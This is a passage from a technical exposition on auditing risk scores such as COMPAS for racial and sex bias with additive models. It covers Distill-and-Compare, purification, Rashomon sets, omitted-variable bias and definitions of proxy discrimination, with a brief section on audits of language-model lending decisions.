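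Chang and colleagues also compared the models' losses for different groups. They used cross-entropy, which is larger when a model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. The last three columns of the table give the change from the ordinary EBM:

| COMPAS defendants | Number | Loss of ordinary EBM | Best-first EBM | EBM without race | EBM without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.49% | +0.10% | +0.23% |
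| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.72% | +0.06% | +0.57% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% | −0.23% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | +1.45% | +0.31% | +0.95% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.48% | +6.08% | −1.14% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.26% | +1.39% | −5.32% |
| Women | 1,175 | 0.564 | +0.82% | −0.30% | +0.99% |

Removing race hardly changes the overall loss but raises it by 6% for Asian defendants, as one would expect if the other graphs mostly fit the larger groups. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. The average loss for the Asian defendants rises by 0.028, or about 0.87 in total, which a model could cause by lowering the probability it gives to one person's actual outcome from 50% to 21%. For the Native American defendants, the increase from removing race is equivalent to lowering one person's probability from 50% to 46%.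 A test set with 15% of the data would contain about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans. The results for Native Americans are also mixed, since the best-first model and the model without sex both did better for them than the ordinary EBM.

The Adult data cover 32,561 people and give firmer results. Removing race from the EBM raised the overall loss by 0.15%, but by 5.61% for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo. Removing sex raised the loss by 5.78% for the 10,771 women and by 1.54% for the men.

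The comparison with the best-first model is less clear here. Its loss was 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category, but also 5.17% higher for white people and 5.27% higher overall. The two models were about equal only in area under the curve (92.8% against 93.0%), which measures how well a model ranks people, not whether its probabilities are right.

### Whether to trust the dense model

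Chang and colleagues recommend dense tree-based methods such as the ordinary EBM for finding possible bias. People can investigate a difference that appears in the race graph, but they may not think to look for one that a sparse method has moved into a correlated feature such as postcode. Chang and colleagues concede, however, that "there is no easy way to judge" which model is more causally correct.

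Replacing the outcomes in six data sets with outcomes generated by additive models made it possible to test how well the methods recover known graphs. Each method tended to do best on data from its own kind of model. When each method's worst result across the generators was scored from 0 to 100, the ordinary EBM averaged 38 and the best-first version 23, which supports the recommendation. However, FLAM had the highest average, 54, despite being one of the sparser methods. The six data sets did not include COMPAS or Adult.

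A dense model can also raise false alarms. In the second version of the city, where $y = 2x$ plus noise, the graph for group should be flat once training is finished. But in the first round, the tree for group fits a difference of about 2, because group 1 has more recorded arrests. If training ends before later rounds have fully corrected this, the graph will show a group effect that isn't in the outcome formula. False alarms may be acceptable in an initial screening, since an investigation can dismiss them, but they make the graph a worse basis for accusing an institution of discrimination.

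*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026), a more recent comparison, found much better agreement between methods. It fitted Californian house prices with four kinds of additive model, including neural additive models and boosted trees that choose their features greedily. The graphs nearly coincided where data were plentiful and diverged only in the sparse tails. Di Cecco concludes that when two methods disagree in a region with plenty of data, at least one of them has not converged. COMPAS contains thousands of Black and white defendants, so by that standard the best-first EBM may have stopped before it made much use of race.

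But the agreement doesn't prove that the graphs are right. In the housing data, the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco points out that the data don't determine how to divide the credit between correlated features like these. Several methods may agree because they all favour smooth curves.

### Group effects hidden in pair terms

Models with pair terms can also represent the same effect in more than one way. Suppose a model adds 1 to the score of everyone in group 1, wherever they live. A developer could store this as a group graph with a gap of 1 between the groups, and a heat map for group and neighbourhood that is all zeros. A flat group graph and a heat map with 1 in both of group 1's cells would give the same predictions. An auditor who looked only at the group graph would find a group effect in the first version but not in the second.

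Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) solve this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* with a procedure they call purification. It subtracts the average of each row of the heat map from that row and adds it to the corresponding value on the single-feature graph. It does the same for the columns, then repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. It also moves any average left in the single-feature graphs to the constant. The predictions never change, and the heat map keeps only the part that no sum of single-feature graphs can express.

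For example, suppose the model adds 1 only for members of group 1 who live in neighbourhood 1. If all four combinations count equally, purification gives:

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 |
| Group graph | −0.25 for group 0, +0.25 for group 1 |
| Neighbourhood graph | −0.25 for neighbourhood 0, +0.25 for neighbourhood 1 |
| Heat map | +0.25 where group and neighbourhood have the same number, −0.25 otherwise |

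The group graph now has a distance of 0.5, the average of an effect of 0 in one neighbourhood and 1 in the other. If only a tenth of each group lived in neighbourhood 1 and the averages were weighted by population, the distance would be 0.1. Purification therefore gives a unique answer only after somebody has chosen the weights.

Lengerich and colleagues applied purification to models of both recidivism and the COMPAS score. The sizes of the single-feature effects changed considerably with purification and with the choice of weights. A boosted-tree model with pairs agreed much better with the other models after purification. EBMs need purification less because they fit the single-feature graphs first and use pairs only for what is left over. It still noticeably changed some of an EBM's graphs for intensive care patients.

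An auditor who only wants to measure direct dependence doesn't need purification, because recomputing a score with a different recorded group gives the same result however the developer divided the contribution between graph and heat map. Purification also does nothing about concurvity between race and postcode. It only rewrites an existing model, so two methods that learned different functions will still disagree.

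### Confidence intervals and ranges of good models

Error bars on the race graph would not necessarily reveal the disagreement. Fang and colleagues developed a way to calculate them for EBMs, but these error bars estimate only how much a graph would change if somebody collected new data and trained a model of the same design again.

The usual approach is to refit the EBM many times on resampled data and see how much the results vary. In simulations with 1,000 cases and five features, intervals made this way should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only 29% of the time. Fang and colleagues instead average the trees during training, where an ordinary EBM adds them up. As training continues, each height on a graph approaches a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Its variance then follows from the weights and the amount of noise, and a 95% interval for feature $k$ at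 the value $x$ is

$$\hat f_k(x) \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma\,\lVert r_k(x)\rVert$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise and $\lVert r_k(x)\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. (One version of the method also has to rescale the graph.) In the same simulations, the new intervals contained the true value 95% of the time and took 3 seconds to compute instead of 26, though the model's predictions were less accurate than the ordinary EBM's.

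The theory doesn't yet cover yes-or-no outcomes, such as a new arrest, or pair terms that share features with other terms. One version of the method assumes that the features' contributions don't overlap, and another allows only limited overlap. These assumptions are least plausible when race has a strong proxy, which is when an auditor would most want a reliable interval.

Even a perfect interval shows only how much the results would vary if the same method were retrained on new data. Suppose the data cover 100,000 residents of the city. If a developer fits a linear model with all three features, the 95% interval for the group term is about 1 ± 0.03. Another developer's method drops any term that reduces the error by less than 5%. The group term reduces it by about 3.4%, so this method will drop the term in practically every new sample, and repeated training will make the group effect appear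 to be zero with almost no uncertainty. The two intervals don't overlap, even though each correctly describes how its own method would behave on new data.

To capture disagreement between methods, researchers study the set of all models whose loss is within some tolerance of the best one. They call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For the city, the best possible error of a linear model whose group coefficient is fixed at $\gamma$ is

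$$4 + 0.138\,(\gamma - 1)^2$$

With a tolerance of 1%, the coefficient can be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.54. With a tolerance of 5%, the range is −0.20 to 2.20, which includes models that ignore the group and some that give group 1 slightly lower scores. Collecting more data doesn't narrow these ranges, because they depend on how much accuracy one is willing to give up.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate this set for additive models with step-shaped graphs, and uses COMPAS as one of its four data sets. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the graph heights, so the good models lie approximately within an ellipsoid. A computer can then quickly find the smallest and largest importance that a feature has in any of these models. Zhong and colleagues also tried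 to map the set by refitting EBMs on resampled data, but the resulting models were too similar. This supports the point about confidence intervals, because repeating one method explores only a small part of the set.

In their results for intensive care patients, one model's graph had a sharp dip at a value that about one patient in 8,000 had. Of 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 also had a downward jump there, while some of the others had an upward jump. With so few patients, either direction made little difference to the loss. Native American defendants make up about one in 560 people in the stricter COMPAS file, so the direction of their effect on a race graph may be similarly uncertain. The importance ranges wouldn't reveal this, because they use the average *absolute* height of a graph, which doesn't indicate direction.

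Newer work searches sets of similarly accurate models for fairer ones. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) finds the highest and lowest values of fairness measures among nearly equally accurate linear models and decision diagrams. The work on additive models that it reviews concerns feature importance, not fairness. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows mathematically that a deliberate search among equally accurate models finds a much fairer one than random selection does. These fairness measures depend on a model's predictions, so they do not show which race graph is right.

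In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extend the search to several model classes at once and find that a feature's importance can vary substantially between classes. A range that covers only additive models may therefore still be too narrow.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers give experts a collection of good models instead of a single one. For an audit of a race graph, that would mean reporting the smallest and largest racial differences among models that predict about equally well and explaining why the chosen model falls where it does in that range.

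## Comparing a risk score with recorded outcomes, feature by feature

Unlike the developer, an outside auditor of a commercial risk score usually can't refit the model, because the company keeps the formula secret and doesn't let outsiders run new cases through it. But the auditor may have a table of each person's features, score and later outcome, like the file ProPublica assembled on COMPAS. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses additive models to find where a score departs from the recorded outcomes in such a table.

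### Two models and a subtraction

The method has five steps:

1. Fit an additive model that predicts the *score* from the features. This is the mimic model. It includes race and sex even if the score does not use them.
2. Fit a second additive model that predicts the *outcome*, such as a new arrest, from the same features of the same people.
3. Put the two models on one scale.
4. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's graph from the mimic model's graph. A positive value means that the score assigns more risk to people with that feature value than the records support.
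5. Attach a confidence interval to each difference.

Suppose a vendor sells the score $2x + 3A$ in the first version of the invented city, where $y = 2x + A$ plus noise. The arrests graphs for the score and the records have the same slope, so their difference is flat. The distance between the groups is 3 in the score's graph and 1 in the records' graph, so the score separates the groups by 2 more than the records do.

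The subtraction works because the difference between two additive models is itself additive:

$$(b^S - b^O) + \sum_j \big( f_j^S(x_j) - f_j^O(x_j) \big)$$

An auditor can subtract one model's predictions from another's, but most kinds of model have no matching parts to subtract. Two decision trees, for example, may split on different features in a different order, so they have no matching parts for age. Linear models do have matching parts, but only one slope per numerical feature. *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that linear and logistic regression showed no difference in how COMPAS scores and recorded outcomes vary with age, while additive models showed one among the youngest defendants.

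COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, while an outcome model works in log-odds, so the two must be put on a common scale. If the log-odds of the outcome rise linearly with the score, converting the units is enough. The Chicago police score runs from 0 to 500, and risk changed little below 350 but rose steeply above it. For that score and Lending Club's, Tan and colleagues first fitted a rising curve to make the relationship linear. This correction removes from the comparison any error shared by everyone with the same score, so the audit tests how a score distributes risk among people, not whether it is too high overall.

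The 2017 version instead divided each graph by its own standard deviation. For a feature with only two values, this leaves only the direction of the effect, so a score that slightly favoured men would look the same as one that greatly favoured them.

For the confidence intervals, Tan and colleagues repeatedly split the data and trained both models on the same splits. The two graphs then share some of their random variation, which the formula for the difference takes into account:

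$$\text{difference} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f^S) + \mathrm{Var}(f^O) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f^S, f^O)}$$

Each interval covers one point on a graph, such as age 50, and not the whole curve. With dozens of ages to compare, a few intervals may exclude zero by chance.

### Tests on scores with known ingredients

Tan and colleagues tried the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. The first estimates whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature zero. This was an easy test, since the score is additive and the data contained all its inputs. A plain linear model also reproduced it perfectly.

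The Chicago score estimates a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police published 16 features but said that the score used only eight. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they carried information about shootings that the police had left out of the score.

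In 2017 Tan and colleagues also planted a bias. They gave a random half of the COMPAS defendants a meaningless label, added 1 to their scores and subtracted 1 from everyone else's, and the method found the difference. But two points is a large gap on a ten-point scale, so this is weak evidence of how well the method detects subtle biases.

### What the audits of COMPAS and Lending Club found

The COMPAS audit used six features. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the number of earlier offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed about the following groups:

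- Black defendants had higher scores, and white defendants lower ones, than the recorded new arrests supported.
- Women had higher scores than the records supported, and men lower ones.
- At ages 18 and 19 the mimic model showed low risk, while the outcome model showed the highest risk of any age.
- Above 70 the intervals did not overlap in the 2018 analysis, although the 2017 version had found too little evidence of a difference.

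Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for such differences. One is a shortage of cases, since only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, 0.5% were over 70, and women were also a small minority. Another is that COMPAS may have a simpler form than the outcome model. When they added pair terms, very young age interacted strongly with sex, the severity of the charge and length of stay. A score without such terms might have to rate all very young people lower to get some of them right. The makers may also have deliberately kept the score simple at extreme ages, or used features missing from the data. Tan and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is correct without further tests.

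The Lending Club audit covered loans that the online lender financed between 2007 and 2011. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This pattern was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its score cautiously and with a delay. The finding doesn't involve a protected attribute, but it shows that an auditor who compares every graph doesn't have to guess beforehand where the problem lies.

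### Features missing from the audit data

A mimic model is useful only if it reproduces the score closely. On COMPAS, its typical error was 2 points, while the scores had a standard deviation of 2.8, so it explained only about half of their variance. Random forests, which are far more flexible, did no better. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only to 1.98, which suggests that the data lacked features rather than people.

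Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. Suppose the score uses a feature that is missing from the data and that also helps to predict the outcome. Both models will then tend to make larger errors on the same people, and their errors will be positively correlated. The table shows the errors of the mimic models with pair terms and the 95% intervals for the correlation:

| Score | Range | Error of additive mimic | Error of random forest | Correlation of errors |
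|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS shows clear signs of a missing feature, which affects how to interpret its race graph. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so if the mimic model can't reproduce the scores without race, race is probably a proxy for something missing from the data.

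The second version of the city, where $y = 2x$ plus noise, shows how this happens. Suppose a vendor's score is $2x + z$, which penalizes residents of neighbourhood 1 in a way the recorded outcomes don't justify. If the auditor has the neighbourhood data, the mimic model's group graph is flat and its neighbourhood graph shows the penalty of 1. If neighbourhood is missing, the group graph shows a distance of 0.6 between the groups, because 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in neighbourhood 1. The auditor then finds a real disparity but attributes it to the wrong feature. The test for missing features would not give a warning, because neighbourhood does not help to predict $y$ and the two models' errors are therefore unrelated. The test can miss features that penalize a group without helping to predict the outcome.

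Auditors are in a much better position if they can send a model new cases. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used a language model to build readable imitations of 32 clinical models. For neural networks, the hardest type to imitate, the imitations accounted for an average of 92% of the variance in log-odds. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in a human analyst's version, and few people could read that many graphs. Results can also depend on the choice of imitation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated a news outlet's audit of Amazon's product recommendations and found that a common method of ranking features by importance gave different orders for different imitations.

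### The dispute over how COMPAS uses age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, agree that an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS but reject the audit's results. They argue that if age correlates with questionnaire answers missing from the file, the mimic model will use age as a proxy for those answers, so its age graph will differ from the way COMPAS uses age. The same applies to the other features.

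They tried to isolate the age term instead. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three scales built from criminal records and questionnaires. Only the two age variables can lower the score. So the lowest score at any age should belong to someone with no record before the current arrest and the least risky answers to everything else. If the data include such a person for most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the age term alone, whatever features are missing.

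According to the guide's formula, that edge should be a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found a curve. In their reconstruction of the violence score, each extra year lowers the raw score by about 0.21 up to age 22, by 0.07 from 22 to 34, and by 0.03 after 48. The curve for general reoffending bends less but also falls throughout. The falling curves conflict with Tan and colleagues' mimic model, which shows low risk for 18- and 19-year-olds. Both results could be right if the youngest defendants usually have low values on the missing questionnaire items, because the mimic's age graph would include that effect and the lower edge would not.

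The shape of the age term affects conclusions about race because the median Black defendant in the data was 27 and the median white defendant was 33. ProPublica estimated the effect of race with a regression that sorted ages into three broad bins. Such a model can't capture steep changes with age within a bin, so it may attribute part of the remaining age difference to race. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, found that age alone explains almost 60% of the variation in the violence score, more than criminal history, sex or race.

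After subtracting their age curve, Rudin and colleagues predicted the rest of the score with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly, and they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. But, as in the invented city, a small improvement in accuracy can hide a sizeable difference between groups. For the general score, adding race to a linear model lowered the root mean squared error from 0.573 to 0.562. If a single difference between two groups produced all of that improvement, it must have been at least 0.22 points, since the variance of a two-group variable can't exceed 0.25. On the reconstructed curve, the score changes by that much over about four years of age for someone under 33. Their conclusion may therefore be too strong, although the calculation doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because missing questionnaire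 items could produce the same difference.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe (now equivant), and Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company said that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they were right about the curve. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history, which weakens their original claim that COMPAS makes little use of it.

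The two sides also disagreed about how much information the score needs. Rudin and colleagues had written that COMPAS was based on up to 137 variables. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 answer to an earlier study, had already said that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the 137 variables assess a person's needs. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues counted up to 26 inputs for the violence score. The counts may differ because the score combines several questions into one scale.

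Rudin and colleagues see the confusion itself as the main problem. Outsiders spent years arguing about a formula that its owner could have published. Northpointe answered that every agency using the score has full access to its variables and logic. Defendants do not have that access. A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after an error on his COMPAS form, and he could not show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues argue that people can debate a published rule even when they disagree about fairness. Their example is a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate is about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, so it also fails ProPublica's test, but everyone can see that age is the reason.

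*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their article, agrees that transparency is fundamental but argues that it is not enough. Judges consider the scores but make the decisions themselves, so even a complete formula leaves out much of what determines whether a defendant goes to jail.

### Biases that cancel in the subtraction

Publishing the formula would make the mimic model unnecessary, but the outcome model would still depend on the records. Suppose that a group's recorded outcomes overstate its actual conduct by $e_O$, and the score overstates it by $e_S$. The subtraction gives

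$$e_S - e_O$$

and the audit finds nothing if the two errors are equal. In the first version of the city, suppose that the extra $A$ in the records is entirely label bias. A vendor whose score is $2x + A$ passes the audit perfectly, because the score contains the same bias as the records. A second vendor somehow corrects for this bias and sells the score $2x$. The audit shows a difference of −1 for group 1, as if this score unfairly favoured them.

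Tan and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination may have biased the COMPAS outcomes. Their result for race means that Black defendants received higher scores than even these arrest records supported. If the records overstate reoffending by Black defendants, the scores were too high by more than the graphs show.

Loans offer a firmer outcome because the lender knows whether each borrower repaid. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared risk estimates with results for about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose model excluded race and gender. The model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Loans to Black borrowers and to men earned lower profits, which suggests these groups received relatively favourable prices. The study compared groups, not feature graphs, but the logic is the same, and the racial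 difference is in the opposite direction from the one in COMPAS. The data cover only loans the lender made, so they can't show whether it wrongly refused other applicants.

### Auditing decisions by language models

Researchers who audit language models with invented cases have no recorded outcomes to compare with the models' answers, but they choose everything the model sees. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that match in features such as income and credit score but differ in whether the applicant's name is associated with Black or white Americans. No missing feature can therefore explain a difference within a pair. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) fits an additive model to language models' answers about 10,000 invented people with six identity attributes. It then looks for combinations of two attributes where the answers differ from what the attributes'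 separate contributions predict.

Even with controlled cases, the details of an audit can matter as much as the attribute it studies. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) independently varied applicants' demographics and the format of the test across five language models, and found demographic differences close to zero. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rating by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, though the gap between the two was within the range of chance. In the versions with reworded applications, those with Black and white names were no longer equally strong, and this alone made the raw averages seem to reverse the racial difference.

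## Leaving the protected attribute out of the model

Many organizations that use risk scores leave race out of them. Race is not an input to COMPAS, the Chicago police score or the online lender's model, and Amsterdam's developers omitted nationality and sex from their welfare model. Omitting an attribute guarantees that the model does not depend on it directly, anyone with the list of inputs can check the omission, and nobody has to defend a graph that gives people points for their race. In some fields, such as lending, the law also restricts the use of such attributes. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, report that policymakers, managers and students commonly propose omission, although researchers have long known that other features can take the attribute's place. For a linear model, one can calculate exactly how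 much of the missing effect each feature takes over.

### How the other graphs absorb the missing effect

Suppose the correct model is

$$y = b + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K + \gamma A + \text{noise}$$

and a developer leaves out $A$. The other features still carry information about it, so there is a best linear prediction of $A$ from them, with weights $d_1$ to $d_K$:

$$A = d_0 + d_1 x_1 + \dots + d_K x_K + r$$

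The remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with every feature, because otherwise different weights would predict $A$ better. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y = (b + \gamma d_0) + (\beta_1 + \gamma d_1)x_1 + \dots + (\beta_K + \gamma d_K)x_K + \gamma r + \text{noise}$$

The last two terms are uncorrelated with the features, so no other coefficients fit better, and least squares will converge to these with enough data. Each remaining coefficient gains the omitted effect $\gamma$ times that feature's weight in predicting $A$. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The new coefficients are biased only as estimates of $\beta_j$, and they are the best available for predicting $y$ without $A$.

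In the first version of the invented city, where $y = 2x + A$ plus noise, $\gamma$ is 1. The weights for arrests and neighbourhood solve

$$1.25\,d_x + 0.15\,d_z = 0.25$$
$$0.15\,d_x + 0.25\,d_z = 0.15$$

The numbers on the left are the variances of $x$ and $z$ and their covariance, and those on the right are the covariances of $x$ and $z$ with $A$. The solution is $d_x \approx 0.14$ and $d_z \approx 0.52$, so the fitted model becomes

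$$0.17 + 2.14x + 0.52z$$

Neighbourhood has no effect of its own but has gained half a point. Arrests have gained less because $x$ varies so much within each group that it predicts group membership less accurately.

Arrests now contribute 2.14 to the group gap and neighbourhood contributes 0.52 × 0.6, or 0.31. The total is about 2.45, compared with 3 when the model includes the group. Leaving out the group therefore removes only a little over half of the group term's contribution of 1. With two groups, the fraction of that contribution that remains always equals the share of the variance in $A$ that the other features can predict linearly, which is 45% here. If 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 lived in neighbourhood 1, 96% would remain and the gap would be 2.96. In the second version of the city, $\gamma$ is zero, so leaving out the group changes nothing and the gap stays at 2.

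The averages conceal larger changes for individuals. These are the scores of residents with an average arrest level of $x = 0.5$:

| Resident | Share of city | Score with group in model | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, neighbourhood 0 | 40% | 1 | 1.24 |
| Group 0, neighbourhood 1 | 10% | 1 | 1.76 |
| Group 1, neighbourhood 0 | 10% | 2 | 1.24 |
| Group 1, neighbourhood 1 | 40% | 2 | 1.76 |

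The change most harms the members of group 0 who live in neighbourhood 1. Their scores rise by 0.76 because most of their neighbours belong to the other group.

The same derivation works for curved graphs. If the outcome is numerical, leaving out $A$ adds to each feature's graph $\gamma$ times that feature's graph in the best additive model for predicting $A$. In the city, with normally distributed $u$, the straight line for arrests would become slightly S-shaped. The formula is only approximate for log-odds.

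Someone who reads the new model sees a graph for arrests and a graph for neighbourhood, and nothing about the group. The step of 0.52 on the neighbourhood graph has an innocent interpretation, which is that people who live there get into more trouble for local reasons. A city where that was true could produce exactly the same two lines. To tell the cities apart, a reader would have to suspect neighbourhood in the first place, obtain data on group membership, and refit the model with the group included, which would flatten the neighbourhood graph. (Deleting the group's graph after training, the main alternative to omission, would leave the neighbourhood graph flat from the start.)

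### What counts as using a proxy

The refitted model seems to use neighbourhood as a proxy for group, but "proxy" is hard to define precisely because almost every feature correlates at least weakly with race or sex.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require two things. Some intermediate computation in the model must be strongly associated with the protected attribute, and it must influence the output. They illustrate this with a bank that decides on home loans:

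- The bank accepts white applicants and rejects Black ones. This is explicit use of race.
- It accepts people from the mostly white ZIP codes and rejects those from the mostly Black ones. This is use through a proxy.
- It accepts people from one white and one Black ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburban. The bank uses ZIP codes, but not in a way that tracks race.
- In white ZIP codes it accepts the applicants who are very interested in a loan, and in Black ones those who are not. If half of each group is very interested, acceptance rates are equal, but the bank still sorts people by race before deciding.

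An audit of acceptance rates would miss the last case. The ZIP code graph of an additive model would also be flat, because the whole pattern would be in the heat map for ZIP code and interest.

For imperfect proxies, Datta and colleagues measure the association between an intermediate result $P$ and the attribute $Z$ as

$$1 - \frac{H(P \mid Z) + H(Z \mid P)}{H(P, Z)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when $P$ takes the value belonging to another, randomly chosen person. A model has $(\epsilon, \delta)$-proxy use if some intermediate result reaches both thresholds, $\epsilon$ for association and $\delta$ for influence.

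The association between a proxy and the protected attribute has to run in both directions. Race does not reveal a person's full ZIP code, even though the ZIP code may reveal race, so only the division of ZIP codes into Black and white areas comes close to being a proxy. Without this condition, the combined inputs of nearly any model would count as a proxy, because enough features together can usually predict race. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether each proxy use is discrimination. Their formal definition represents these people as an "oracle" that approves or rejects each case.

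Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the idea to models that add up contributions. A component is any sum that takes between 0% and 100% of each feature's term:

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_K\beta_K x_K, \quad 0 \le \alpha_j \le 1$$

Its association with the attribute is their squared correlation, and its influence is $\mathrm{Var}(P)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the model's score. Partial terms matter because a mixture can track the attribute better than any single feature does. For the city's model without the group term, the definitions give:

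| Component | Association with group | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood term | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Arrests term | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Neighbourhood term and 6% of arrests term | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Neighbourhood term and 18% of arrests term | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Whole score | 0.25 | 1 |

The third row is the omitted group effect itself, $0.14x + 0.52z$, which has the strongest association of any component.

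Checking every mixture by hand is impossible, so Yeom and colleagues use optimization to find the most influential one whose association with the protected attribute exceeds a chosen threshold. The exact problem can be hard to solve. A faster approximation never misses a proxy but sometimes flags a mixture that isn't one.

They first tried it on the Chicago police score, using a linear model that imitated the score and explained about 80% of its variance. They found only weak proxies: every component whose association with race was at least 0.05 had an influence of at most 0.01. They then trained their own model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, using the 90 variables left after they removed those that measured race directly. For the protected attribute, they used the difference between a community's percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest association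 between any single variable and this difference was 0.73, but a component built from 58 variables reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. A reader would not find that component by going through the 90 graphs one at a time.

Yeom and colleagues also report that the model amplified bias, because its predictions had an association of 0.65 with race, compared with 0.48 for the actual crime rates. Predictions leave out the random variation in crime rates, and leaving it out is enough to raise a squared correlation, so the difference is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks. In the city, even the correct model's scores have an association of 0.36 with the group, compared with 0.22 for the outcomes.

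### Features that predict the outcome and reveal the group

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives an example that challenges definitions based on association. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant predicts who will get sickle-cell anaemia. The variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result also correlates with race. If a model used the result, it would count as a proxy for race under a simple definition that requires only correlation and influence. That seems odd, because the test is much more closely connected to the disease. The two-way measure helps somewhat, because most people of any race lack the variant and race therefore predicts the test result poorly. But it fails in a similar example, where a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women. Locker room and sex predict each other perfectly, even if a model uses the locker room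 only to predict which exit someone will take.

People who call ZIP code a proxy for race may mean that it predicts race, that a lender's model uses it, or that the model uses it because it predicts race. Tschantz separates these claims and adds others, such as the claim that using the proxy causes a difference in the final decisions. Even the first claim depends on the population, since a feature might correlate with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole.

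The third claim deals best with the sickle-cell test. Tschantz takes it from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who hold that a feature is a proxy if its usefulness comes from its link to the attribute. Such a feature should add no information about the outcome once the attribute is known. The sickle-cell test still predicts the disease among people of the same race, so it is not a proxy. The city's neighbourhood variable is one, because it adds no information about $y$ among people of the same group with the same arrests.

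Arrests are harder to classify. They predict $y$ within each group, which makes them a legitimate predictor on this test, but a small part of their coefficient replaces the group term. Comparing the models with and without the group separates the two parts. Neighbourhood's coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0 when the group enters the model, so all of it was substituting for the group. The arrests coefficient falls from 2.14 to 2, so only 0.14 of it was substitution. Researchers have used this comparison to study whether credit-based insurance scores stand in for income.

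The comparison can mislead when features overlap heavily. In Tschantz's example, two features both equal the outcome. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 when the model includes both, and a coefficient of 1 when it includes only one. Whichever feature the auditor tests will look like a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, which tends to drop redundant features, may keep either one. Additive models have the same problem, since their fitting methods also differ in how they divide credit between correlated features.

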